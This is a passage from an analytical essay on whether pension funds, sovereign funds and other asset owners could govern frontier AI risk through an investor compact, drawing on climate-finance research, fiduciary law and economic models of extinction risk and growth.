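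Vandenbergh and Gilligan explain their reasoning most clearly in an earlier article, *Beyond Gridlock* (2015). Analysts usually compare policies by how far emissions would fall if everyone complied and by how many people would change their behaviour. Vandenbergh and Gilligan add a third test, "policy plasticity", which is the extent to which an organisation can put the policy into effect. A carbon tax does best on the first test but badly on the third, because legislatures won't pass it. Companies can require their suppliers to cut emissions without a legislature's approval. Each decade of delay also raises the cost of dealing with climate change by about 40%.

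In the article's abstract they estimate that private measures could cut emissions by about a billion tons of carbon dioxide a year between 2016 and 2025. This would not meet the usual climate targets, but combined with other efforts it offered "a reasonable chance of buying a decade". The extra time is useful only if governments act in it, and that decade has ended with the United States still lacking a national carbon tax or trading scheme.

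The argument is somewhat weaker for AI. Much private climate action saves money by cutting wasted fuel, whereas a safety test that delays a release usually costs money. Every ton of avoided emissions also helps, but one AI developer's caution doesn't make a careless competitor's model safer. Private action on AI would therefore have to cover most developers before it gave governments much more time to act. It could still produce things a regulator could later use, such as trained auditors and tested standards. Vandenbergh (2015) similarly argues in *Reconceptualizing the Future of Environmental Law* that many private initiatives can complement a carbon price after governments adopt one.

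In his review, Farber sorts private initiatives by whether people act alone or together, and whether they change only their own conduct or create incentives for others. A group that creates incentives for others acts most like a regulator, and Friedman's compact belongs in that class. An endowment that quietly sells its AI shares falls outside it because it acts alone and changes only its own conduct.

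### A temporary institution for governments to take over

Foundations could instead spend money on building public rules. In *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) propose that one or more philanthropists give tens of millions of dollars to set up an international body immediately. It would employ 50 to 60 experts for up to three years, then pass to the United Nations.

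The institution would design and test a licensing and registration scheme for powerful AI systems in advance. If a small country wanted to license these systems but had nobody who knew how, the institution would help its legislators turn the scheme into law. A second country could adopt the same scheme, so that companies faced compatible rules and had less to gain by moving. The staff would also develop ways to detect harmful systems and bring together the bodies that now write competing technical standards. None of this would bind a company until a government acted, so the paper calls the institution interim and says it needs a democratic mandate to succeed in the long run.

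Their main precedent is Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, who pledged $1 billion to United Nations causes in 1997 while the United States was withholding its dues. They also cite the Gates Foundation, which gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–2019, second only to the $893 million from the United States. Both examples show that private money can support an international body, but governments had created those bodies decades earlier. Harris and Deb want private money to come first. They acknowledge that philanthropic wealth is never apolitical and ask for checks on the funders' power. (Deb is a managing director at Omidyar Network, itself a funder of technology policy.)

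The plan avoids the hardest problem in Friedman's because it needs neither a critical mass of owners nor influence over AI companies. One foundation could pay for it. Part of its rationale is out of date. Harris and Deb wrote that no intergovernmental body had a role in governing AI, but the United Nations has since created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) offer advice on the new forum's agenda in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* and want the United Nations to lead. The forum lets governments talk but doesn't give them a full-time staff to help draft laws, so the more practical half of the proposal may still be useful.

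### Does private action delay public rules?

All these proposals assume that private action helps bring about public rules, or at least does not hinder them. Tariq Fancy, BlackRock's former chief investment officer for sustainable investing, came to believe that it does hinder them. In his 2021 essay *The Secret Diary of a "Sustainable Investor"*, he argued that fund managers have to pursue returns, so sustainable funds change little that profit would not have changed anyway. He called sustainable investing a dangerous placebo because the public hears that finance is dealing with climate change and puts less pressure on governments for measures that would work, such as a carbon tax.

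Researchers can test the second half of this argument, which is a claim about what people do when they hear of private action. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017), later published in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental regulation. The researchers gave each group information about companies' voluntary programmes and measured support for government rules. According to a related study, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, the research covered six environmental issues.

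Fairly modest programmes made all three groups, even the activists, less keen on strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. In a summary for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra explains that companies might exploit this by doing more than the law requires, which signals that stricter rules are unnecessary.

Florian Heeb, Julian Kölbel, Stefano Ramelli and Anna Vasileva tested the claim on investors, using a sample chosen to represent the Swiss population and a real national vote on climate law. They gave some participants the chance to invest in a climate-conscious fund. If Fancy were right, people who invested in it should have supported the law less. The researchers found no such loss of support.

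The two results are compatible. Malhotra and colleagues told people that an industry was solving its own problem, which is a reason to think a law less necessary. The Swiss participants were only offered the chance to invest in one fund, which plainly left most of the problem unsolved. Partial programmes had no effect in the American experiments either, so a single fund should not be expected to have one. The Swiss participants were also considering a law that was already before the country, and many of them presumably had firm opinions on it. The Swiss result therefore gives little reason to think that an industry-wide agreement would leave support for a law intact.

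That is what Friedman wants. The compact works only if almost every frontier developer accepts its conditions, yet in the American experiments nearly complete participation was what weakened demand for regulation. Such participation is also easier to reach in AI than in most industries because there are so few frontier developers. The worst outcome would be a weak audit that all of them pass. However, results about the environment may not carry over to AI, because voters know less about AI and may react differently. An experiment that measures opinions soon after people read about a programme also cannot show how they will vote years later.

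How much this matters depends on how likely a law is to begin with. Suppose a law would remove 80% of the danger and an investors' compact 10%, and that the compact adds nothing once the law is in force. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, waiting for it removes 24% of the danger on average. Adding a compact that leaves this chance unchanged raises the average to 31%. If the compact reduces the law's chance to 20%, the average falls back to 24%, and any larger reduction makes the compact harmful. But if the law never had more than a 10% chance, the compact is worth having even if it prevents the law from passing, because the compact is certain to remove 10% of the danger, while waiting for the law would remove at most 8% on average.

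Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad reach a related conclusion in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a mathematical model of activists, companies and a regulator. In their model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. When no regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which benefits the activists. When one is active, they do so to keep it from stepping in. For a treaty, Friedman's belief that governments won't agree is therefore also his best answer to Fancy. It is a weaker answer where a single government could soon legislate, as the European Union already has.

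Investors can reduce the danger by asking for legislation while setting their own conditions, though Friedman's outline does not require them to seek it. Companies often gain from delaying strict rules, but a universal owner that fears a catastrophe has no such interest. It could make support for regulation a condition of investing, or at least refuse to finance a company that promises its investors safety while lobbying against safety rules.

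## The case that asset owners cannot or should not govern technology

Investor pressure works only if funds act on their interest in the whole economy, whether that pressure replaces public rules or helps to bring them about. Some critics think funds won't do this, because the people who manage the money and run the companies have narrower interests and duties. Others worry that funds will act, and argue that they have no right to. Most of the detailed work on the first objection is about climate change, US law and asset managers, so only part of it counts against a compact of asset owners on AI.

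### Why index fund managers do so little

*Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs* (Kahan and Rock, 2023) goes through the figures in Condon's climate example. If BlackRock makes ExxonMobil and Chevron cut their emissions by 40% and their share prices fall by 20%, its portfolio loses $6.3 billion on the two companies and gains $9.7 billion on its other holdings, a net gain of $3.4 billion. But that gain belongs to BlackRock's clients. If the firm charges them 0.1% of their assets a year (an assumed figure), it earns an extra $3.4 million a year, and it has to use that money to pay for the research and the fight with the two companies.

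*Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) argues that index fund managers have strong incentives to spend too little on stewardship and to defer too much to company executives. It compares this prediction with what the managers do and fail to do as shareholders, and finds that the evidence generally fits. A manager that hopes to run a company's staff pension plan has a further reason not to oppose that company's executives.

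Kahan and Rock think this view is too gloomy. They accept that fees give managers a much weaker incentive than their clients have, and that other business interests can far outweigh it, but point out that even a small fee on gains across such large portfolios is worth having. They also think managers have stronger reasons to restrain a harmful company than its own executives do.

This argument is mostly about managers. If the nurse's pension fund gains $100 million, the whole sum goes towards its members' pensions, though its trustees and staff may see none of it, as Kahan and Rock point out about CalPERS. An owner that wants more stewardship can still ask for it and pay for it, as Japan's GPIF did. Gordon notes that managers are often agents of institutions that can decide for themselves what they want.

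### What a portfolio leaves out

Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, assumes that index fund managers generally serve their clients' interests but still expects little from them. He uses "portfolio primacy" to mean maximising the value of a whole portfolio, even at the expense of some companies in it.

Asset owners cannot govern many companies because insiders control them. Tallarita looked at 253 oil, gas and coal companies in one of the broadest share indices that funds track. Companies in which insiders, such as a founder or a government, own more than 20% of the shares make up 61% of the group's value, and 94% of the value of those outside the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. An insider with most of his wealth in one company has little reason to sacrifice that wealth for other people's portfolios. Asset owners face the same obstacle at technology companies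 that their founders control.

Harm also affects a portfolio only when it reaches the companies in it. A large company can move its offices away from a flooding coast, while the people who live there remain. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people, but Tallarita found that they account for only 8% of the revenues of the companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds. He adds that a fund would have reason to support measures that protect its companies at consumers' expense.

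Funds probably discount the future more steeply than most climate experts think society should. Suppose a measure will bring $1 trillion of benefits in 2150. Tallarita calculates that a fund owning 1% of the world economy would spend up to $809 million on it in 2023 at a discount rate of 2% a year, but no more than $2 million at 7%, which is closer to the stock market's rate.

These last two points count for little for extinction from AI, which would spare nobody and which people who take it seriously often expect within decades. If the $1 trillion arrived after ten years instead of 127, the fund would pay up to $8.2 billion at a 2% discount rate and $5.1 billion at 7%, so the choice of rate would matter much less. The objection is stronger for lesser harms, since a portfolio might well gain from AI that put the fund's own members out of work.

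Tallarita also simulated an emissions cut to show how one manager's clients can have opposing interests. The cut takes $1 trillion off the value of oil companies and adds $1.2 trillion to the value of all other companies, so an investor who owned the whole market would gain. Tallarita calculated the effect on the twenty BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street index funds with the largest stakes in ExxonMobil. State Street's S&P 500 fund, with $411.5 billion, gains $2.6 billion. Its energy fund has only $25.3 billion but loses $4.2 billion, because oil companies lose about 17% of their value while other companies gain only about 1%. State Street owes a duty to the investors in each fund and cannot make one group pay for another.

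The result depends heavily on his assumptions. BlackRock and Vanguard gain in this version, but most of the twenty funds lose in another, where large companies benefit proportionally less than small ones. Asset owners have a milder form of the problem. Norway's fund invests for a single state, so it has no energy investors to placate. Kahan and Rock observe that CalPERS and other pension funds often hold separate pools for different groups of members. Those groups presumably differ much less than the customers of an energy fund and an index fund.

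### Directors with a duty to one company

Kahan and Rock's central legal objection also applies to asset owners, because it concerns the directors who would have to carry out the owners' wishes. Shareholders elect the directors, but the directors must serve that company for the benefit of all its shareholders. Kahan and Rock cite an 1877 case in which the majority shareholder of a toll-bridge company wanted to let people cross for free. This would have helped the majority shareholder, but the court blocked it because the company had to run the bridge for the profit of every shareholder. Widening directors' duties to include employees would not help a universal owner either, since ExxonMobil's workers, for example, each have one job and no portfolio of jobs to offset losing it.

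Kahan and Rock imagine that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street openly agree to elect new boards at ExxonMobil and Chevron, which then carry out Condon's 40% cut. The shares fall by 20%, and other shareholders sue. The directors are in serious legal trouble, because the campaign that elected them is close to an admission that they would put some shareholders' outside interests ahead of the company's. The three managers might also be liable, either because together they controlled the companies or because they helped the directors breach their duty. If they held more than 10% as a group, they would probably also have to hand over any profit from buying and selling the shares within six months, which is a problem for funds that trade constantly.

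Shareholders may generally vote purely in their own interest, but directors will find a resolution harder to adopt if a fund campaigns for it on the ground that it will help the fund's other holdings. Kahan and Rock therefore expect funds to act alone and to present their actions as good for the company. That approach would work for precautions that cost a developer almost nothing, but not for Friedman's compact if an audit could delay a valuable release, because the compact is a public agreement among investors who say they are protecting everything else they own.

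Condon's figures can also be used to estimate how much it matters if competitors pump the oil that ExxonMobil leaves in the ground. BlackRock breaks even if they cancel out 35% of the climate benefit. Kahan and Rock cite an estimate that substitution would undo around 50%, which would turn BlackRock's $3.4 billion gain into a loss of about $1.5 billion. Condon's calculation, which predates their critique, counts no benefit to employees or the public. It is therefore still evidence against the view that a fund must be altruistic to intervene, but the gain it projects is too small to withstand substitution on that scale.

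Some measures provoke no such response. If ExxonMobil fits energy-efficient windows in its offices, no competitor profits by fitting worse ones. Similarly, if an AI developer protects its models from theft, its competitors probably don't profit by protecting theirs less. But if it delays a release for six months, it gives them a chance to get ahead.

Gordon thinks Kahan and Rock misread the law. Courts have often let directors favour one group of shareholders. The oil company Sinclair made a subsidiary pay so much in dividends that the subsidiary could not afford to explore for oil. Delaware's Supreme Court treated this as an ordinary business decision because all the shareholders received their proportionate share. Gordon sees no reason why a board that may accommodate a controlling shareholder may not also accommodate the diversified investors who own most of the company. Everyone who buys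 shares in a large public company knows that such investors dominate it and so cannot claim to be surprised.

Directors may also choose the period over which they pursue shareholder value. In Gordon's view, a board could rationally cut emissions now to help prevent a catastrophe that would overwhelm the company itself. The board of an AI developer could make the same argument about extinction without appealing to shareholders' portfolios. The argument would give cautious directors a legal defence, but it gives other directors little reason to be cautious. In the worked example of the untested model, the developer's own shareholders gain from the release at any risk below about 17%.

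*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a Delaware decision that partly supports Gordon. The court refused to compel directors to serve diversified investors, but by the article's reading, directors may still consider those investors' wishes. The court also outlined ways for a company to commit to serving them. Funds that finance an unlisted AI developer could ask for such a commitment in its founding documents, which would be much easier than getting one from an established listed company.

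In *Fiduciary Deadlock*, Tallarita argues that portfolio primacy creates conflicts among the duties that managers owe to fund investors, directors to shareholders, and controlling shareholders to minority shareholders. He sees no way to resolve these conflicts except to abandon portfolio primacy.

Gordon believes the real barriers are practical. He concedes that a diversified investor might not support a cut by ExxonMobil that Saudi Aramco would cancel out, unless the investor saw the cut as a political step toward government restraint. Kemp and colleagues hold a similar view on that point.

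### Could the same owners raise prices?

If directors are allowed to favour diversified investors, they might do so in ways that hurt the public. An investor who owns two competing airlines, for instance, would earn more if both raised their fares. Kahan and Rock cite a 2018 study by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, which found evidence that such common ownership had raised ticket prices in the United States. Tallarita cites an estimate by Florian Ederer and Bruno Pellegrino that the growth of common ownership between 1994 and 2018 caused a massive transfer of welfare from consumers to producers.

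The airline result is contested. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined it in 2022 and found that the link with prices came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the airlines. In later work with Xavier Vives, Azar himself attributed the original finding to common owners that are less diversified than universal owners. That is plausible, because a universal owner also owns companies that buy tickets for their staff, so higher fares reduce its returns from those companies, though it doesn't bear the higher fares that families pay.

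Supporters of a compact should not be too pleased if the sceptics are right about airlines. If large shareholders cannot make airlines compete less fiercely on price, one has to wonder whether they could make AI developers race less fiercely. (The cases do differ. Funds can demand safety audits in public, while nobody would announce a campaign for higher fares.)

Kahan and Rock agree that reducing harm to outsiders benefits society and that reducing competition does not, but observers often cannot tell which an investor is doing. A fund that presses oil companies to produce less may care about the climate or about the price of oil, and critics already speak of "climate cartels". Gordon replies that systematic stewardship prevents damage to the whole economy, which would hurt employees and consumers as well as shareholders. This is a good defence of the aim, but pursuing it could still harm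 consumers. If funds persuaded every frontier developer to delay its next model, existing models would face less competition and could stay expensive for longer. A compact that required audits and left prices, output and release dates alone would carry less of this risk, but it would also give investors less control over the pace of development.

### Who gave them the authority?

Even if a compact overcame all these problems, the nurse would not have chosen her pension fund's trustees as regulators of AI. She joined the fund to get a pension, perhaps because her job required it. Her neighbour, who has no pension, never had any say over the trustees. If the compact relied on asset managers to cast its votes, even fewer people would be in charge. Tallarita cites a projection that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street will vote 41% of the shares in S&P 500 companies by 2039.

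The left's version of this objection is that rule by investors favors the wealthy. Shareholders vote in proportion to what they own, so savers in rich countries have more say than savers in poor ones, and people without savings have none. Those people's losses are also the least likely to show up in a portfolio's returns. Critics on the left may accept that the funds mean well but still think that a public danger calls for a public decision, and they may share Fancy's fear that private action makes such a decision less likely.

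People on the right worry more that politicians will take over the funds. The Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford, published an article on Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would transfer half the shares of the leading AI companies to a federal fund with votes and board seats. According to the article, elected officials would inevitably face pressure to use those votes for purposes other than long-run returns. It also warns that investors and founders may put less into an industry that the government has singled out.

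Americans had a similar argument in the 1930s, when the new Social Security programme was expected to build up large reserves. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator who supported the programme, worried that investing the reserves in private companies would concentrate too much power in Washington. Many supporters of the New Deal shared this worry, and Congress restricted the reserves to special government bonds. The federal government gave up the chance to become a universal owner for reasons that had little to do with returns.

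The Hoover article's preferred model is Canada's CPP Investments, which manages more than C$700 billion. Its directors are selected through an independent process that emphasizes professional expertise, and the board, not elected officials, sets investment policy. Politicians cannot easily change the law governing the fund because they need broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. These protections also make it hard for voters to influence the fund. The Canadian model therefore partly answers the objection from the right but makes the objection from the left harder to answer.

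Sovereign funds can fail both tests. Some of the richest belong to governments that voters cannot remove, including those of Saudi Arabia, Abu Dhabi and China. Friedman wants sovereign funds among his founding members. A government with its own AI ambitions could push for standards that slow foreign companies more than domestic ones. It might also hope to use safety audits to learn how other countries' models work. Friedman's independent non-profit could keep the details of audits from members, but the members would still have to agree on what the audits required.

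Defenders of the compact can answer that a fund has no neutral option. If it buys an AI developer's new shares and asks nothing about safety, it still uses savers' money to help pay for whatever the company does next, and savers have no more consented to that than to the fund making safety demands. Gordon makes a related point about banks when he asks whether shareholders should leave the prevention of financial catastrophe entirely to the Federal Reserve. He argues that shareholder voting makes their involvement legitimate, since shareholders can vote out directors they find too cautious.

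This is a good answer to anyone who thinks funds should stay out of it. But it doesn't settle who should write the conditions, and the nurse has no part in the vote that Gordon relies on, though funds and managers do. Conditions are easiest to defend when they serve something nearly every saver wants, such as not dying in a man-made catastrophe. Even then, savers may disagree about how much delay to accept, especially if they expect AI to pay for their pensions or cure their illnesses.

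### Asking the savers

Funds could ask their members. Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets reported in 2021 on a Dutch pension fund that gave its members a real vote on its sustainable investment policy. About two-thirds of participants wanted the fund to press companies harder on the United Nations' development goals, even when they expected this to reduce returns. That is encouraging for a compact, but support for widely admired goals is weak evidence that members would support withholding money from a profitable AI company.

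A vote that binds the whole fund works better than letting each saver pick a cautious investment option. A saver who picks that option on her own may earn less and barely reduces the danger, so she has a reason to leave it to others. A successful vote for caution moves everyone's money together.

Members can say whether they want any conditions and how much of their return they would give up for them, but they can't be expected to judge which tests an auditor should run. The trustees can leave those technical standards to specialists. The same members would probably answer differently if the question mentioned only smaller pensions than if it mentioned only catastrophe, so a fair ballot would have to mention both. If few members voted, the trustees would have little more authority than before.

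A members' ballot still leaves out everyone without a pension, and a sovereign fund has no members to consult. In a democracy, parliament can speak for the public instead. Norway's parliament already debates how the country's fund should use its ownership rights. The Hoover article treats these debates as a sign that even a well-governed fund is open to political pressure, but they are also the closest any of these funds comes to having the public's permission.

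## Do diversified owners lose more than they gain from AI risk?

Friedman thinks a fund's duty to earn long-term returns already requires caution, whether or not its members vote for it. That seemed true in the example of the untested model, where a 1% risk to the world's $200 trillion of assets far outweighed a 20% gain for one $1 trillion developer, but the example included no gains for anyone else. People who think AI could end the world often also think it could make the rest of the economy far more productive, and a universal owner would share in that gain too.

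### When the whole portfolio gains

Suppose the step also raises the value of every other asset by a fraction *x*. The other assets are worth $199 trillion, so if nothing goes wrong the owners of everything end up with 200.2 + 199*x* trillion dollars. They have a 99% chance of this and a 1% chance of nothing, so on average they come out ahead when

0.99 × (200.2 + 199*x*) > 200

which requires *x* to be more than about 0.9%. If the new model makes everything else 2% more valuable, expected wealth rises from $200 trillion to about $202.1 trillion. A fund that counts only expected returns should then let the developer go ahead and accept a 1% chance of total loss.

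If owners judge AI only by expected returns, larger gains justify larger risks. Owners who expect AI to double the value of everything should accept any chance below 50% of losing it all, and owners who expect a tenfold rise should accept any chance below 90%. Hardly anyone would call that prudent, which suggests that expected returns are the wrong measure. But Friedman's argument relies on the duty to earn returns, so he can't easily abandon that measure.

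The fund still has a reason to want the developer to be careful. Suppose the model would make everything else 2% more valuable, a gain of $4.2 trillion, and six more months of testing would halve the risk to 0.5%. The lower risk would be worth about $1 trillion to the owners of everything, while receiving the gain half a year late would cost them only about $140 billion at a discount rate of 7%. They would accept the untested release if they had no alternative, but they would much prefer the tested one. This supports Friedman's case, which is for audits rather than a ban.

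Delaying AI for testing helps a diversified owner less if AI would transform the economy. If the delay postponed a rise in world growth from 2% to 10% a year, everyone would be about 4% poorer at every later date. Testing would then have to reduce the risk by about four percentage points to justify the delay.

Delay might not reduce the danger in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if each level of technology carries some risk per year, moving faster means spending fewer years at the dangerous levels. A richer society is also willing to give up more for safety. However, their main result is about speeding up all technology together, including the protective kind, and they accept that it can fail if policy is bad enough or if the speed itself creates the danger. Their argument is therefore much weaker against holding back a single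 model until someone has tested it than against slowing technology in general.

### What savers would accept

A fund with a purely financial mandate counts the assets its members would lose but not the value of their lives. Suppose a nurse has $300,000 in her pension fund. A 1% chance of extinction then costs the fund an expected $3,000. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The fund therefore understates her loss by a factor of more than thirty, and this excludes the value she places on her children's lives.

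Jones had earlier built a model of how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for growth. In the simpler version, which Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets out first, a society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g*, which he sets at 10%, and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. All the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then enjoy their new level of consumption forever. The society should keep going as long as

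δ × *v* ≤ *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of American life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6 today.

If people valued their second million dollars as much as their first, *v* would be 1. A fund that counts only expected returns values money this way and would accept a risk of up to 10% a year, while the average American would accept about 1.7%.

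The fund would also never stop using the AI, because its *v* stays at 1. People's *v* rises as they grow richer, since extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, until the AI is no longer worth the risk. With δ at 1%, the fund's expected wealth keeps growing by about 9% a year, while the chance that anyone is still alive falls to 37% after 100 years and 5% after 300.

How soon people stop running the AI depends on their risk aversion, γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. At γ = 2 or more, the benefit of consumption has an upper limit, however rich people become. With δ at 1%, a society with γ = 1 runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. A society with γ = 2 stops after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If δ is 2%, no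 society in the model with γ of 1 or more should run the AI, although the fund would still run it. Jones says he made up both values of δ, so these results are useful for showing which factors matter but not for setting a safety standard.

His second version replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that the society should accept for each of four possible benefits.

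| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, longer lives are a much better reason to gamble than greater wealth, because the possible gain and the possible loss are both years of life. Longer lives are a cost to a defined benefit fund, however, because members who live to 200 draw their pensions for longer. The nurse might therefore want to take a risk for medical cures even though her fund has a financial reason to avoid it.

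Friedman credits asset owners with long horizons, but in Jones's model a longer horizon does not always lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the society gives more weight to the future it could lose. If AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because a patient society puts great weight on the longer lives of later generations.

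Jones's formula also implies that poorer people should accept larger risks. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a risk of up to 4% a year, and someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%. Most pension savings belong to people in rich countries, so even a fund that followed its members' wishes perfectly might hold AI back more than the world's poor would like.

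Friedman could reply that pension funds don't simply maximise expected returns, since they diversify and buy bonds because they dislike large losses. But a rule that handles ordinary losses sensibly can produce extreme results when the possible loss is extinction. If a fund maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, a common way to model caution, then having nothing is infinitely bad, and the fund should refuse even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction whatever the gain. Jones avoids this by giving death a value of zero and life a positive value. Trustees who wanted to do the same would have to decide what their members' survival is worth, which they can't work out from a return target.

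The case for spending more on safety depends less on these choices. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society invests far too little in safety, even under logarithmic preferences, which make people more willing to gamble than any others in Jones's table. Jones later finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even without counting future generations.

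### Disasters that leave survivors

A pension fund has a stronger motive to prevent a disaster that halves the value of everything than to prevent extinction, because after the disaster it would still have pensions to pay. This is true even though, on expected returns alone, the disaster is only half as bad. If a defined benefit fund with $100 billion of assets owes pensions worth $90 billion, halving its assets would leave it $40 billion short, and the employer or the taxpayer would have to find the money. Extinction would eliminate both the assets and the pensions owed, so on paper the fund would lose only its $10 billion surplus.

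Economists who study asset prices similarly distinguish rare disasters from human extinction. In a rare disaster, assets still pay something when people badly need money, so investors value safe bonds highly. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) assume that investors place no value on money that arrives after extinction.

The article republished by Pension Policy International bases its whole case to American public pension funds on harms that people would survive. It cites a study by Ortec Finance, which found that failure to cut emissions could reduce US pension funds' investment returns by nearly 50% by 2040. It also warns that cheaper ways of building AI could mean that much of the money now going into data centres is wasted. Trustees can include such losses in a financial forecast. These losses justify pressing technology companies for clean electricity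 and sensible budgets, but they justify controls on dangerous models only if trustees also expect those models to cause something like a pandemic or a long failure of the payments system.

### What interest rates reveal

If investors expected either enormous growth or extinction within a few decades, interest rates should be high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain why. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Savings become scarce, so borrowers have to pay more for them. In the textbook version, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

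*r* = ρ + γ*g* + δ

where ρ measures impatience and the other symbols mean the same as in Jones's model. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as AI that raises world growth above 30% a year. If markets firmly expected that, the real interest rate would be above 30% even at γ = 1.

Actual rates are far below this. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, they offered two explanations for low rates: transformative AI is probably decades away, or markets are badly wrong about it.

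The first explanation should not reassure a trustee much. An extinction risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 3% over thirty years but would raise the interest rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little to distinguish from ordinary movements. Halperin himself says that even a rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect from interest rates.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for smaller changes by examining US government bond yields around 30 releases of major models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields should have risen if each release had made investors expect more growth or more danger. The declines clustered around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

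In the simplest model, this means that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty) by about 0.1 percentage points. One would not expect investors to draw either conclusion from news of faster progress.

The puzzle may come from the model used. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes an abstract by Caleb Maresca, whose model allows for differences between households. In his results, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI could shift wealth towards people who own risky assets and leave those who buy safe bonds expecting to consume less. If so, low rates don't show that investors doubt transformative AI.

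Technology companies are spending as if they expect large gains. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investments in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match this spending.

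Share prices are an even poorer guide, because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them. Suppose a share's dividend grows by 2% a year and investors require a return of 6%. The standard formula divides the dividend by the difference between the two rates, so the share is worth 25 times its dividend. If growth rises to 3% and γ is 2, the required return rises by twice as much, to 8%, and the share is worth only 20 times its dividend. An owner who keeps the share receives higher dividends from then on, but a trustee who looked only at today's price would think growth had made the fund poorer.

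The extinction risk a reckless developer creates also does not make its capital more expensive than a careful developer's, unless investors decide to charge it more. Andrews and Farboodi show that when two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices does not depend on the chance of extinction, since extinction makes both payments worthless. This is a good argument for something like Friedman's compact, because ordinary trading will not raise reckless developers' cost of capital for creating that risk.

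### How much of a fund is already in AI

A fund's answer also depends on how much of its money is in AI companies. Marta Khomyn argued in October 2026 that most investors could no longer avoid AI risk. The S&P 500 had risen about 10% since April, but without Apple, Microsoft, Meta and the chipmakers Nvidia, Micron and AMD it would have risen only about 4%. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and OpenAI was expected to follow in 2027. Index funds will have to buy each company's shares if it joins an index they track.

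Norway's fund is similarly concentrated. *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*, a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline, notes that the fund's ten largest holdings, mostly American technology companies such as Nvidia, Apple and Amazon, make up more than 20% of its share portfolio. Suppose a risky step makes ten companies like these 20% more valuable and leaves the value of all others unchanged. A fund with a fifth of its money in the ten gains 4%, and if it considers only expected returns, it should accept up to a 3.8% chance of losing everything. In the original example, where the developer was 0.5% of all assets, the limit was 0.1%.

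A fall in AI share prices is a different danger from an AI catastrophe, and it can give a fund the opposite incentive. If the same ten companies lost half their value, the fund would lose 10% before counting any damage to its other shares. Trustees who fear such a loss have a reason to want AI companies to stay profitable, and may dislike safety conditions that slow those companies down. Khomyn does not expect market incentives to make AI safe enough, and wants governments to require independent testing before powerful models are released.

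### Norway's choice over its technology shares

Norway has already had to weigh its fund's principles against its technology holdings. Under the fund's ethical guidelines, an independent Council on Ethics recommended which companies to sell, and the central bank's board usually agreed. In 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar over Israel's use of its bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank, and the US government protested. On 4 November parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend ethical divestment while a commission reviewed the rules (Bloomberg, *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments*, 2025).

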